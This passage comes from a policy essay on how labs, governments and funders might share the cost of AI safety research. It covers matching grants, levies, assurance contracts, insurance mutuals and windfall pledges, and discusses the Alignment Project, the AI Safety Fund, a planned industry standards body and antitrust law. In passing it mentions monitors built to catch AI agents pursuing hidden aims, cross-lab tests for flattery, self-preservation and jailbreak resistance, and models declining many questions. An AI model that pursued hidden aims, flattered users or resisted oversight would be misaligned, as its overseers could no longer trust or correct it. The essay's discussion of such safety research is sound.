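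Sharing a test facility makes economic sense because its fixed costs are large. Suppose a facility costs 30 a year and ten countries each value it at 5. None would build it alone, but if each paid 3, each would gain 2. If the facility published everything, a country could leave, pay nothing and gain 5. The members could prevent this by giving detailed results only to those who pay, while still publishing warnings about serious dangers. A research fund is harder to sustain, because most of its findings would be useful only if developers everywhere could read them.

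Middle powers could also share some things that the United States and China can't, such as a computing centre or tests of dangerous AI abilities. Sharing these would be risky for two countries racing for the lead, but middle powers have less to fear from each other because they aren't competing for it. Some, such as India and Japan, would still want to keep some military information secret.

The larger difficulty is access to closed models, which a test facility can examine properly only if their developers cooperate. A company could refuse to deal with a small country, but it would lose far more sales by refusing the EU, India and Japan together. The proposal's market rules are therefore at least as important as its funding. They would do less about open-weight models, which people can download even if no company sells them in the country.

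In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that AI safety advocates should appeal to middle powers' national interests instead of to global governance. A government that accepts slower growth for the good of the world may soon face voters who notice only the slower growth. This is a serious problem for a fund that studies distant catastrophes, but less of one for a facility that checks whether a model is safe to use in a country's hospitals and power stations.

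Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, suggest a similar test for joint projects on publicly run AI. They recommend problems where each participant's self-interest outweighs the trouble of cooperating, and where voters and politicians can see the value. Brookings also wants middle powers to keep their joint efforts modest, to preserve their choices and bargaining power. By these standards, incident reporting and a shared test facility would be sensible places to start, while a large research fund would be risky until the members had learned to trust each other.

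LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. These countries would need to agree on how to divide the cost as well as on their aims. If one of the ten countries in the example valued the facility at only 2, an equal charge of 3 would leave it worse off, and it would have good reason to drop out.

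## Ways to divide the cost

Unequal charges can drive members away too, even when they look fair. In the illustrative two-lab model with full spillover, lab A pays for 100 units of research and lab B pays nothing, though 256 units would be best for the two together. One natural way to divide a bill of 256 is by marginal benefit, or what one more unit of research is worth to each lab. At 256 units that is 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, so A would pay 160 and B 96. A's payoff would rise from 100 to 160. But B already gets 100 units for nothing, so its payoff would fall from 120 to 96 and it would refuse.

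With 256 units, A's payoff is 64 plus B's payment, so A gets more than 100 only if B pays more than 36. B's payoff is 192 minus the payment, so B gets more than 120 only if it pays less than 72. Both labs therefore gain only if B pays between 36 and 72. At the midpoint, 54, each gains 18.

An outside funder, such as a government or a foundation, can raise the amount of research to 256 units without a contribution from B. If the funder covers 37.5% of A's bill, each unit costs A 0.625, and A buys 256 units.

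| Arrangement | A pays | B pays | Funder pays | Research | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Shares follow marginal benefit | 160 | 96 | 0 | 256 | 160 | 96 |
| Labs split the gain equally | 202 | 54 | 0 | 256 | 118 | 138 |
| Funder covers 37.5% of A's bill | 160 | 0 | 96 | 256 | 160 | 192 |
| Funder spends 96 on research of its own | 4 | 0 | 96 | 100 | 196 | 120 |

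In the last two rows the funder spends the same amount, but the results are very different. When it pays for separate research and publishes the findings, A needs only four more units to reach the 100 it wants, so A cuts its own spending by 96 and the total doesn't change.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who pays | What limits free-riding | Information it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
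| **Matching grant:** a funder covers part of what a lab spends | The lab and the funder | Research becomes cheaper for the lab | Who benefits, and what the lab would have spent anyway | The lab relabels other work as safety research |
| **Levy** on revenue or computing power | Every lab the law covers | Payment is compulsory | Reliable figures for sales or chip use | Labs move abroad, or the levy is too small to add research |
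| **Assurance contract:** a pledge that binds only if enough others join | The labs or states that sign | A refusal can cancel the project | What each party would gain | One party blocks it, or each hopes to be left out |
| **Dominant assurance contract:** the same, with a bonus for signers if too few join | The signers, or the organiser if it fails | Signing pays even if others refuse | What each party would gain | The organiser misjudges this and pays bonuses for nothing |
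| **Research joint venture** | Members, sometimes with a government | Outsiders don't get the results | What each member really contributes | Members hold back their best work, and outsiders stay unsafe |
| **Mutual insurance** that funds research | Insured labs, through premiums | A legal duty to buy cover | How likely and how costly accidents are | The insurer ignores losses it doesn't cover |
| **Windfall pledge** | A lab that makes an enormous profit | The pledge needs every competitor's signature | Who is competing, and what counts as a windfall | The money comes too late, or the winner won't pay |

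### Matching grants and levies

The right rate for a matching grant is the share of the benefit that goes to everyone except the lab doing the research. In the two-lab model, that is B's share, 37.5%. If the rest of the world gained as much as the two labs together, the rate would be about 69%. The labs have strong reason to dispute any estimate of how much others benefit, because the rate depends on it.

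A simple match also pays for research that A would have done anyway. The funder pays 96, of which 37.5 goes towards A's first 100 units. If the funder matched only spending above 100, it would still get 256 units but would pay only 58.5. But A would then have a reason to cut its research in whichever year the funder used as the baseline.

The 58.5 is within the range B would accept, so B could fund the match itself. A's payoff would be 122.5 and B's 133.5, both higher than before. B would be paying a competitor to do more research, which may be hard to explain to its shareholders.

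A levy does not require consent, but how much each lab pays depends on what is charged for. Suppose A has 80% of the two labs' revenue and half of their computing power. A revenue levy that raised 256 would charge B about 51, and both labs would gain. A levy on computing power that raised the same amount would charge B 128 and leave it much worse off. Charging for computing power may still be the better policy if it tracks danger more closely than revenue does, since a lab can train a dangerous model before it has many customers.

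A small levy may add no research. If it raised 80 for a joint programme, A would cut its own spending to 20 and the total would stay at 100. This would shift some of the cost to B, which might be fairer, but it wouldn't make anyone's systems safer. This result assumes that the joint programme does the same work A would have done. A levy that funded other topics would add more research.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

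Suppose A promises 202 and B promises 54, and neither owes anything unless both sign. If B refuses, the project is cancelled and B's payoff returns to 120, whereas signing would give it 138. B can no longer count on A to continue at the higher level without it.

With more labs, the organiser has to decide how many signatures to require. For five labs with a stake of 10 each, the best total contribution is 2,500 units. If all five must sign and contribute 500, each gets a payoff of 500, compared with an average of 180 when they act separately. But any lab that doesn't believe in the danger can block the project by refusing to sign. If four signatures are enough and each signer contributes 625, a signer gets 375 while the fifth lab gets 1,000, so every lab would rather be the one that doesn't sign.

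An ordinary assurance contract can also fail because each lab expects the others not to sign. A dominant assurance contract, which the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998, addresses this with a bonus. Suppose the organiser promises 5 to any lab that signs if the other doesn't. By signing, B then gets 138 rather than 120 if A also signs, and 125 rather than 120 if A refuses. A has similar reasons to sign, so both do and the organiser never pays the bonus.

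The organiser has to know roughly what each lab would gain, and labs may lie about it. If B convinced everyone that its stake was 4 instead of 6, the best plan would seem to be 196 units, and an equal split of the supposed gain would have B contribute only 24. B's true payoff would be 144, up from 138 if it were honest. A's payoff would fall from 118 to 108, and the total amount of research would fall by 60 units.

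### Joint ventures that keep results inside

A research joint venture can put more pressure on B by giving its results only to members. On its own, B would do 36 units of research and have a payoff of 36. Inside the venture, it would do better even if it paid the full 96 it refused before, and it would agree to pay up to 156.

The threat does harm if B refuses to give in and relies on its own 36 units. Where a failure at one lab could hurt everyone, the members would be punishing themselves too. They could limit the harm by publishing fixes for serious dangers and keeping only the less urgent results private, but this would weaken the threat. Competition law also limits what rivals may do together.

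The best-known precedent is SEMATECH, a joint venture that 14 American chipmakers set up in 1987 to improve their manufacturing methods. The US government matched the members' contributions, paying about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Members paid about 1% of their chip sales, subject to a minimum and a maximum. They worked together on processes and equipment they all needed while still competing over chips. AI labs could similarly collaborate on evaluations while keeping their models to themselves. A charge on sales is easy to check, but no formula can ensure that companies send their best engineers to work on the shared project.

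### Insurance as a joint research budget

An insurer saves money when its customers become safer, so it has a reason to fund safety research. But if it covers only one of several labs, much of the benefit goes to labs it doesn't insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore proposes requiring frontier labs to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A mutual covering both labs A and B would count the benefit to both. The mandate would in effect force the labs into a joint venture on safety research, and B couldn't leave even if it thought its premium was too high.

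The proposal would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure. A lab with a captive would meet the legal requirement without sharing anything. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

His main precedent is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners saw that one operator's carelessness could ruin them all. The industry set up a mutual insurer and an institute that inspects plants, does research and collects good practices. Owners must belong to the institute to buy insurance from the mutual, and the inspections affect their premiums. Federal regulators can still revoke a plant's licence, and the institute once got a plant owner's senior executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulators.

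The operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary commercial pool before the accident, so insurance alone didn't prevent it. Trout accepts this and takes it as evidence that mutuals handle collective problems better. One industry's history isn't enough to show this, because the accident may have made the owners more careful regardless of who insured them.

Trout expects that an insurance mandate would help research on evaluations for dangerous capabilities, on controlling untrustworthy AI agents and possibly on interpretability. He doesn't expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' current products. Insurers would also have little reason to study disasters so large that the policy limit covers only a small fraction of the loss. Insurance would therefore suit accidents big enough to bankrupt a lab but small enough that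 someone could still pay the claims.

### Windfall pledges

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give away much of any extremely large profit from transformative AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. They found that it could make labs more careful, because each lab has less to lose if another lab wins the race.

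If labs pledge a share p of the prize, they behave as if enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's win, were multiplied by

(1 − p) / (1 − p·d)

where d is the "donation enmity", which runs from 0 if a lab values donated money as much as its own to 1 if it cares nothing for the causes that receive it.

Suppose enmity is at its maximum of 1, every lab knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. Without a pledge, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. Now suppose all labs pledge three-quarters of the prize to causes they value at 80% of money in hand, so d is 0.2. Effective enmity falls to about 0.29, and the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.85 even though it gives most of the prize away, and each loser's rises from 0 to 0.6.

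The result depends on labs caring about the causes. If d is 1, the multiplier is also 1, so the pledge would cost the winner money without making anyone more careful.

Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract that binds a lab that wins a windfall only if every competitor has signed. They find that labs have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that they seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The contract would be hard to enforce, because a company with that much wealth might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A new competitor could also appear after the others had signed.

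A windfall pledge is a poor way to fund safety research, whatever its effect on racing. It pays nothing until transformative AI has produced its profits, which is probably after the endgame, and the good causes it funds needn't include research. A lab that wanted to fund safety research through such a pledge would have to pay some of the money in advance.

### The Alignment Project

The largest government-led joint fund, the UK's Alignment Project, is a voluntary coalition in which each contributor decides what to give, so none of these instruments quite describes it. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

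OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic would also provide computing. Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute and several foundations have joined too. Google, Meta and xAI aren't on the project's list of backers, although Google DeepMind runs its own grant programme.

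The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. The winners include economists studying how to design rules and incentives around AI systems, and physicists trying to make training more predictable, work that labs may have little commercial reason to pay for.

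A common way to keep a contributor willing is to spend its money at home, and Canada's contribution may be an example. The Government of Canada (2025) promised CA$1 million through CIFAR. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced the contribution together with four Canadian projects, which will each receive up to $165,000 a year. At the full rate, those four would use up $1 million in about a year and a half. If the money does stay in Canada, Canadian politicians have something to show for it and other countries still benefit from published results, but the global initiative gives up some freedom to fund the best proposals from any country.

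In February, the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for the second round would open in the summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had planned around the summer round would have had to look elsewhere for funding. Voluntary funds generally struggle to provide continuous support, which an alignment theorist may need for several years.

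The delay doesn't seem to reflect a general retreat from safety. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. The money could fund another round of grants, but it could just as easily go to testing powerful models before release, which The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions as part of the institute's work.

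The contributions are small relative to the contributors' means. OpenAI's £5.6 million was worth $7.5 million, less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, which is well above $7.5 billion. The gift was also within the range of experts' estimates for the cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability to contribute, since a fast-growing lab can have high sales and still lose money. Even so, a 0.1% levy on, say, $100 billion of industry revenue would raise $100 million a year, nearly three times the project's whole first round.

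Labs can be more generous with their own products than with cash. Britain's new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). That is about 36 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, but the figures aren't comparable because credits probably cost a lab much less than their list price, particularly when it has spare chips. Credits also get a government used to the lab's models. But for a university team that can't afford computing, they may be worth as much as cash.

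### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's fund is older and smaller. It has raised a little over $10 million since October 2023, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with three foundations and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. If the four companies had provided all $10 million in equal parts, each would have paid $2.5 million over three years. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the whole fund equals about 19 minutes of its sales. Most of those sales are unrelated to frontier AI, but it is hard to find a measure by which the contribution is large.

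Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, after the fund had begun, and neither appears among the fund's supporters. They can still read the published research like anyone else. This is a mild case of free-riding, since both may pay membership fees and fund other work, but it suggests that a company can join an industry body without committing to share research costs.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first, in April 2024, was open only to research on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That rule excluded work on future systems, which labs have the least commercial reason to do themselves. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, reports that the second round gave more than $5 million to 11 groups out of over 100 applicants. Many of these groups are building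 tests or monitors that the member companies could use, for example to catch AI agents that pursue hidden aims.

The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, then took charge of the fund's grants for independent research on those companies' products. The remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. As of September 2026, the Forum's news list showed no further grants or contributions to the fund.

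### Does joint money add to a lab's own spending?

A lab could give to a joint fund and cut its own safety budget by the same amount. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant lets the Alignment Project fund more of the proposals that had already passed review, and doesn't influence the selection. The grant quite plausibly increased the number of projects, since 41 shortlisted proposals were still unfunded afterwards. At the average size, it would have paid for about 12 projects. But none of this shows whether OpenAI cut its own safety budget.

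Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the grant "complements our internal alignment work". OpenAI argues that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit a lab's plans. If that division is real, the grant replaces little of OpenAI's own research, because the company wasn't going to do the outsiders' work anyway. But OpenAI has an interest in describing the grant this way, and it doesn't publish the spending figures needed to check the claim.

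The SEMATECH consortium provides better evidence, though from another industry. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership led chipmakers to cut their total research spending by about $300 million. Members may have spent less because sharing results saved them from repeating each other's experiments, or because they reduced their own efforts, and spending figures can't show which. The cut also raised the possibility that members would have paid for the joint work without the government's $100 million a year.

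Replacing some of a lab's internal safety spending with contributions to a joint fund could even help the safety commons. Suppose the lab publishes half of its safety research, while the fund publishes everything. If the lab moves 10 units of spending from its own teams to the fund, and both do equally good work, total research stays the same but published research rises by five units. The lab's own systems might become less safe, however, if the people it let go had been adapting published methods to its models.

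Outside grants are least likely to replace labs' own spending when they go to research that labs weren't going to fund. This supports large grants for work with little commercial value. The foundation Coefficient Giving has made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation that plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on how hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, comes from a single funder and took six weeks to arrange. But it gives labs no new incentive to fund theory themselves, and a lab that expects philanthropists to pay for it has less reason to start.

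Funders sometimes check whether a grant would only replace other money, but they check applicants rather than donors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes another of the institute's programmes, which asks applicants for research that wouldn't happen without its money. A joint fund could apply a similar test to its donors by counting a lab's contribution only if the lab's own safety spending hadn't fallen. An auditor would have to see the lab's accounts for staff and computing, and agree with the lab in advance on which teams count as safety research.

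## Industry bodies, antitrust law and who is left out

Labs can also contribute in kind, by warning each other about attacks and accidents or by testing each other's models. This costs far less than a research programme and does not require a lab to disclose its finances. But a lab that withholds what it knows is harder to detect than one that misses a payment.

### Sharing warnings and tests

Besides running the AI Safety Fund, the Frontier Model Forum gives its members a private channel for warnings. In March 2025 it announced that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers weaknesses in frontier models, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

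The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the members tell each other. The Forum announced no minimum contribution and no penalty for a member that only listens.

A minimum would be hard to design. Suppose one lab has 30 serious incidents in a year and reports five of them, while another has five and reports them all. A rule that members receive only as much as they give would treat the two labs alike, and would also encourage trivial reports. Someone with access to both labs' records would have to tell them apart. In American aviation, the federal regulator runs a data-sharing programme with the airlines, so a public body is at least involved. Deaths in civil aviation have fallen from about 3,200 in 1972 to about 400 in a typical recent year, though better aircraft and training must account for much of the fall.

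OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI's tests included resistance to jailbreaks and the tendency to invent facts. When tested for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. The labs had settled on different balances between caution and usefulness, and such differences are easier to see when both labs' models take the same test.

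A swap of tests between two labs leaves little room for free-riding, because each can see whether the other has delivered and can refuse to swap again if it hasn't. Swaps don't scale well, though. If every lab tests every other, three labs need six sets of tests and nine labs need 72, whereas a shared testing body could cover nine labs with nine sets.

The 2025 tests also covered only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the labs may have feared attention from regulators if they worked together on unreleased ones. A wish to keep upcoming models secret from rivals would explain the choice just as well.

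### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On September 24, 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early November there was no credible report that it had launched.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already confirmed the three companies were working on such a body. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that the working group had been meeting since July, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the leading labs had to set up a standards body even if the government didn't back it. Most of the other details come from unnamed people and may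 change.

The fullest account of the plan is 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

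They have good reason to doubt it. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre, whose new name refers to "Super Intelligence", has no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its research, so what it learns from testing models no longer reaches the safety commons.

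Most of the authority's planned work concerns standards, so it would mainly affect whether labs use what is already known. Its incident rules could add data to the commons if labs can read each other's reports. Testing would come closest to joint research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose July proposal started the project, wrote that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to pay for skilled staff and computing power. This would resemble a levy that labs imposed on themselves. But running established tests on each new model is inspection, so testing would add to the commons only if the authority also developed new tests and shared the methods.

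The companies modeled their planned AI authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the business, and the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI authority would start without that supervision and that its enforcement powers remain unspecified. A lab that didn't want to pay or report could presumably stay out.

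| | What labs exchange | Who may see it | Who checks | A lab that gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum agreement** | Warnings about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members | No outside checker announced | Faces no announced penalty |
| **OpenAI–Anthropic tests** | Results of tests on released models | Everybody | Each lab sees what the other delivers | Loses its partner next time |
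| **Planned standards authority** | Incident reports and perhaps test results | Undecided | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the authority | Undecided |

### Which practices are risky to share?

Some safety practices are much less risky to share than others. The ratings below are one person's subjective judgments from early 2024, so they are a starting point for discussion rather than evidence. "Risk" covers both legal trouble and the danger of helping rivals build more powerful systems.

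| Practice | Safety gain from sharing | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) | High | Low |
| Information security | High | Low |
| Risk assessment | Moderate | Low |
| Dividing duties so that no employee can release a model alone | Moderate | Low |
| Outside audits | Low | Low |
| Background checks on staff | Low | Low |
| Evaluations | High | High |
| Alignment methods | High | High |
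| Incident reporting | Moderate | High |

Evaluations and alignment methods, which make up much of what people mean by safety research, are both valuable and risky to share. A rival can learn from an evaluation that a model has a dangerous ability that is also worth money, and some alignment methods make models more capable. The practices that carry little risk are mostly about how to run a company, so a club that shared only those would avoid these problems but add little to research.

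The ratings for information security and incident reporting are uncertain. The rater also wrote that security might be one of the riskier practices to share and that incident reporting was one of the safer ones. Both views make sense, because the risk depends on how much detail a lab shares. Cybersecurity companies manage this risk by publishing general advice and keeping the details within small groups.

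Sharing almost any practice carries two more risks. Customers harmed when a jointly designed safeguard fails might sue every lab that helped design it. And labs that copy each other may all copy the same mistake.

### What exclusion achieves and what it costs

Like a research joint venture, a club limits free-riding by keeping its results from labs that don't pay. This works well when a result benefits only the lab that uses it. For example, if a lab can't use a shared tool that saves engineers time, only that lab is worse off.

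Excluding an outsider works badly when the outsider's failure would hurt the members. In the earlier example of two careful developers and a careless one, a method that halved the risk from any developer using it brought the joint risk to 10.9% if only the careful two adopted it and 5.9% if all three did. Suppose the careful two form a club around the method, and each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Excluding the careless developer then raises their combined expected losses by about 99.

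Against this they might hope for a membership fee of, say, 30. Withholding the method to get the fee is better for them than giving the method away only if the careless developer is more than about 77% likely to give in. The careless developer can do the same calculation and may hold out because it expects the members to give way first, and by these figures it would often be right.

A club can avoid this problem by excluding outsiders from something other than safety knowledge. It could offer only paying members votes on its standards, discounted time on a test facility, or a certificate that customers and insurers look for. Going without these benefits doesn't make an outsider's system more dangerous. The certificate puts the most pressure on outsiders, because a lab without one might lose business. A body that accredits auditors could easily offer one. But a certificate also gives members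 power over who can sell AI, the kind of power competition law exists to restrain.

### What American antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

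Joint testing, incident reports, shared methods, pooled computing power and common standards would usually fall under the rule of reason. The hard case is an agreement among several labs that if one of them finds a dangerous capability, all will stop developing that type of model until they have a safeguard. Felstead thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available, but notes that a court could readily see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output.

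He finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Section 1 covers only agreements, so it would not apply if OpenAI stopped competing on its own. Assisting the rival would require the rival's consent, which could make it an agreement. But the charter is so vague about when the promise applies that it may never lead to one.

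In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats reports of jailbreaks and model weaknesses as similar to that information. It is riskier for labs to discuss what unreleased models can do, when they will come out or how much a lab is investing in training, because these subjects bear on how the companies compete.

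Cost sharing could create antitrust problems by accident. A levy or an assurance contract needs figures for each lab's revenue, computing power or expected gain, which are the figures competitors should be most careful about exchanging. An independent administrator could collect them and tell each lab only its own bill.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act deals specifically with joint research. Congress passed its first version in 1984, three years before the chipmakers set up SEMATECH. Courts judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, and the venture may recover its legal fees. If it has notified the authorities, it pays a successful plaintiff only the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount.

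The act covers theoretical work, experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research results, which is nearly everything a joint safety programme would do. Labs that want to pool research therefore already have fairly good protection. The act expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it doesn't protect labs that want to pause together.

Felstead proposes an amendment to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. Congress could also copy the 2015 cybersecurity law, which exempts exchanges of threat information from antitrust law altogether. It would be quicker for the Justice Department and the FTC to restore the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a section on AI safety. A lab can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular plan.

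The department seems open to this. Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division in September 2026, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. According to Mondaq, such guidance would bind only the agencies. Courts might find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue.

### Do the labs need a waiver?

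In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between labs on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" before competitors could coordinate.

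OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, disagreed. He said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that the three didn't need a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was more hostile. He said that when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off", because the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let existing companies act together. He called the combination "moat-digging". He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. In December 2024 he voted against withdrawing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so he doesn't oppose all guidance for companies that work together.

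Two officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security.

Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they were talking about different things. Labs probably don't need a waiver to exchange jailbreaks or test each other's models, and the 2025 tests went ahead without one, but they might need one to agree to slow down together. The request also seems to have grown beyond a narrow waiver for conversations. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

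Cooperation between AI companies carries a real legal risk, at least when it aims to slow development. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that on September 18, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous but allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow its development. They cite Amodei's essay calling for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it. The case may fail, since executives can support a proposal in an essay without agreeing to carry it out together. Even so, it could make company lawyers wary of cooperation that carries much less legal risk.

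Antitrust law is a poor reason for labs not to fund research together. A lab that cites it could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and publish the answer.

### Meta, smaller labs and open models

The labs first planned a standards body with federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but that it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan says only that the draft lacked support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

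In a 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because far more people can examine them, and that they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. The same reasoning counts against a club. If everyone can study the models, the companies that make them have less need for a private channel, and a standards body run by three closed labs would concentrate control in a few companies.

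This argument has some merit, since outside researchers do much of their safety work on open-weight models. But a model's weights don't show what accidents the developer has had or which dangers it found in testing, so open developers also have information worth sharing. Meta has moved away from the letter's position, releasing Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. It also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it evidently doesn't object to every industry body.

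Another argument against coordination is that a cautious lab can delay its own model whenever it likes, without its rivals' agreement and without breaking antitrust law. This is a good answer to a lab that uses the lack of a waiver as an excuse for carelessness, but a weaker one to racing, in which a lab that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objects mainly to who writes the rules. He accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and argued that a few companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't set rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has commercial interests too, but he doesn't oppose all commitments. BetaKit reports that Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security.

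Under the plan 李 describes, Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the authority's first round of evaluations. They might have to meet its standards later, once their models became capable enough. The authority would set that threshold, and the working group hadn't settled who could become a member. A developer could therefore be bound by rules that its larger competitors had written while it was still outside the authority.

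The details of those rules could decide whether developers can release open-weight models at all. If a standard required developers to monitor users and withdraw a model when something goes wrong, a closed lab could comply. No open-weight model could pass, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A standard based on how well a model's protections survive further training would also be demanding, but open developers could at least try to meet it. It is reasonable to ask more of them before release, since they can't take a model back afterwards.

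Any fixed compliance cost also burdens small labs more than large ones. If, for illustration, testing and auditing a model cost $20 million, a lab with $200 million in revenue would pay 10% of it, while a lab with $50 billion would pay 0.04%. FINRA avoids part of this problem by basing its main fee on each firm's revenue. The AI authority could do the same and reserve some votes for small and open developers, which would also make Ferguson's suspicion harder to sustain.

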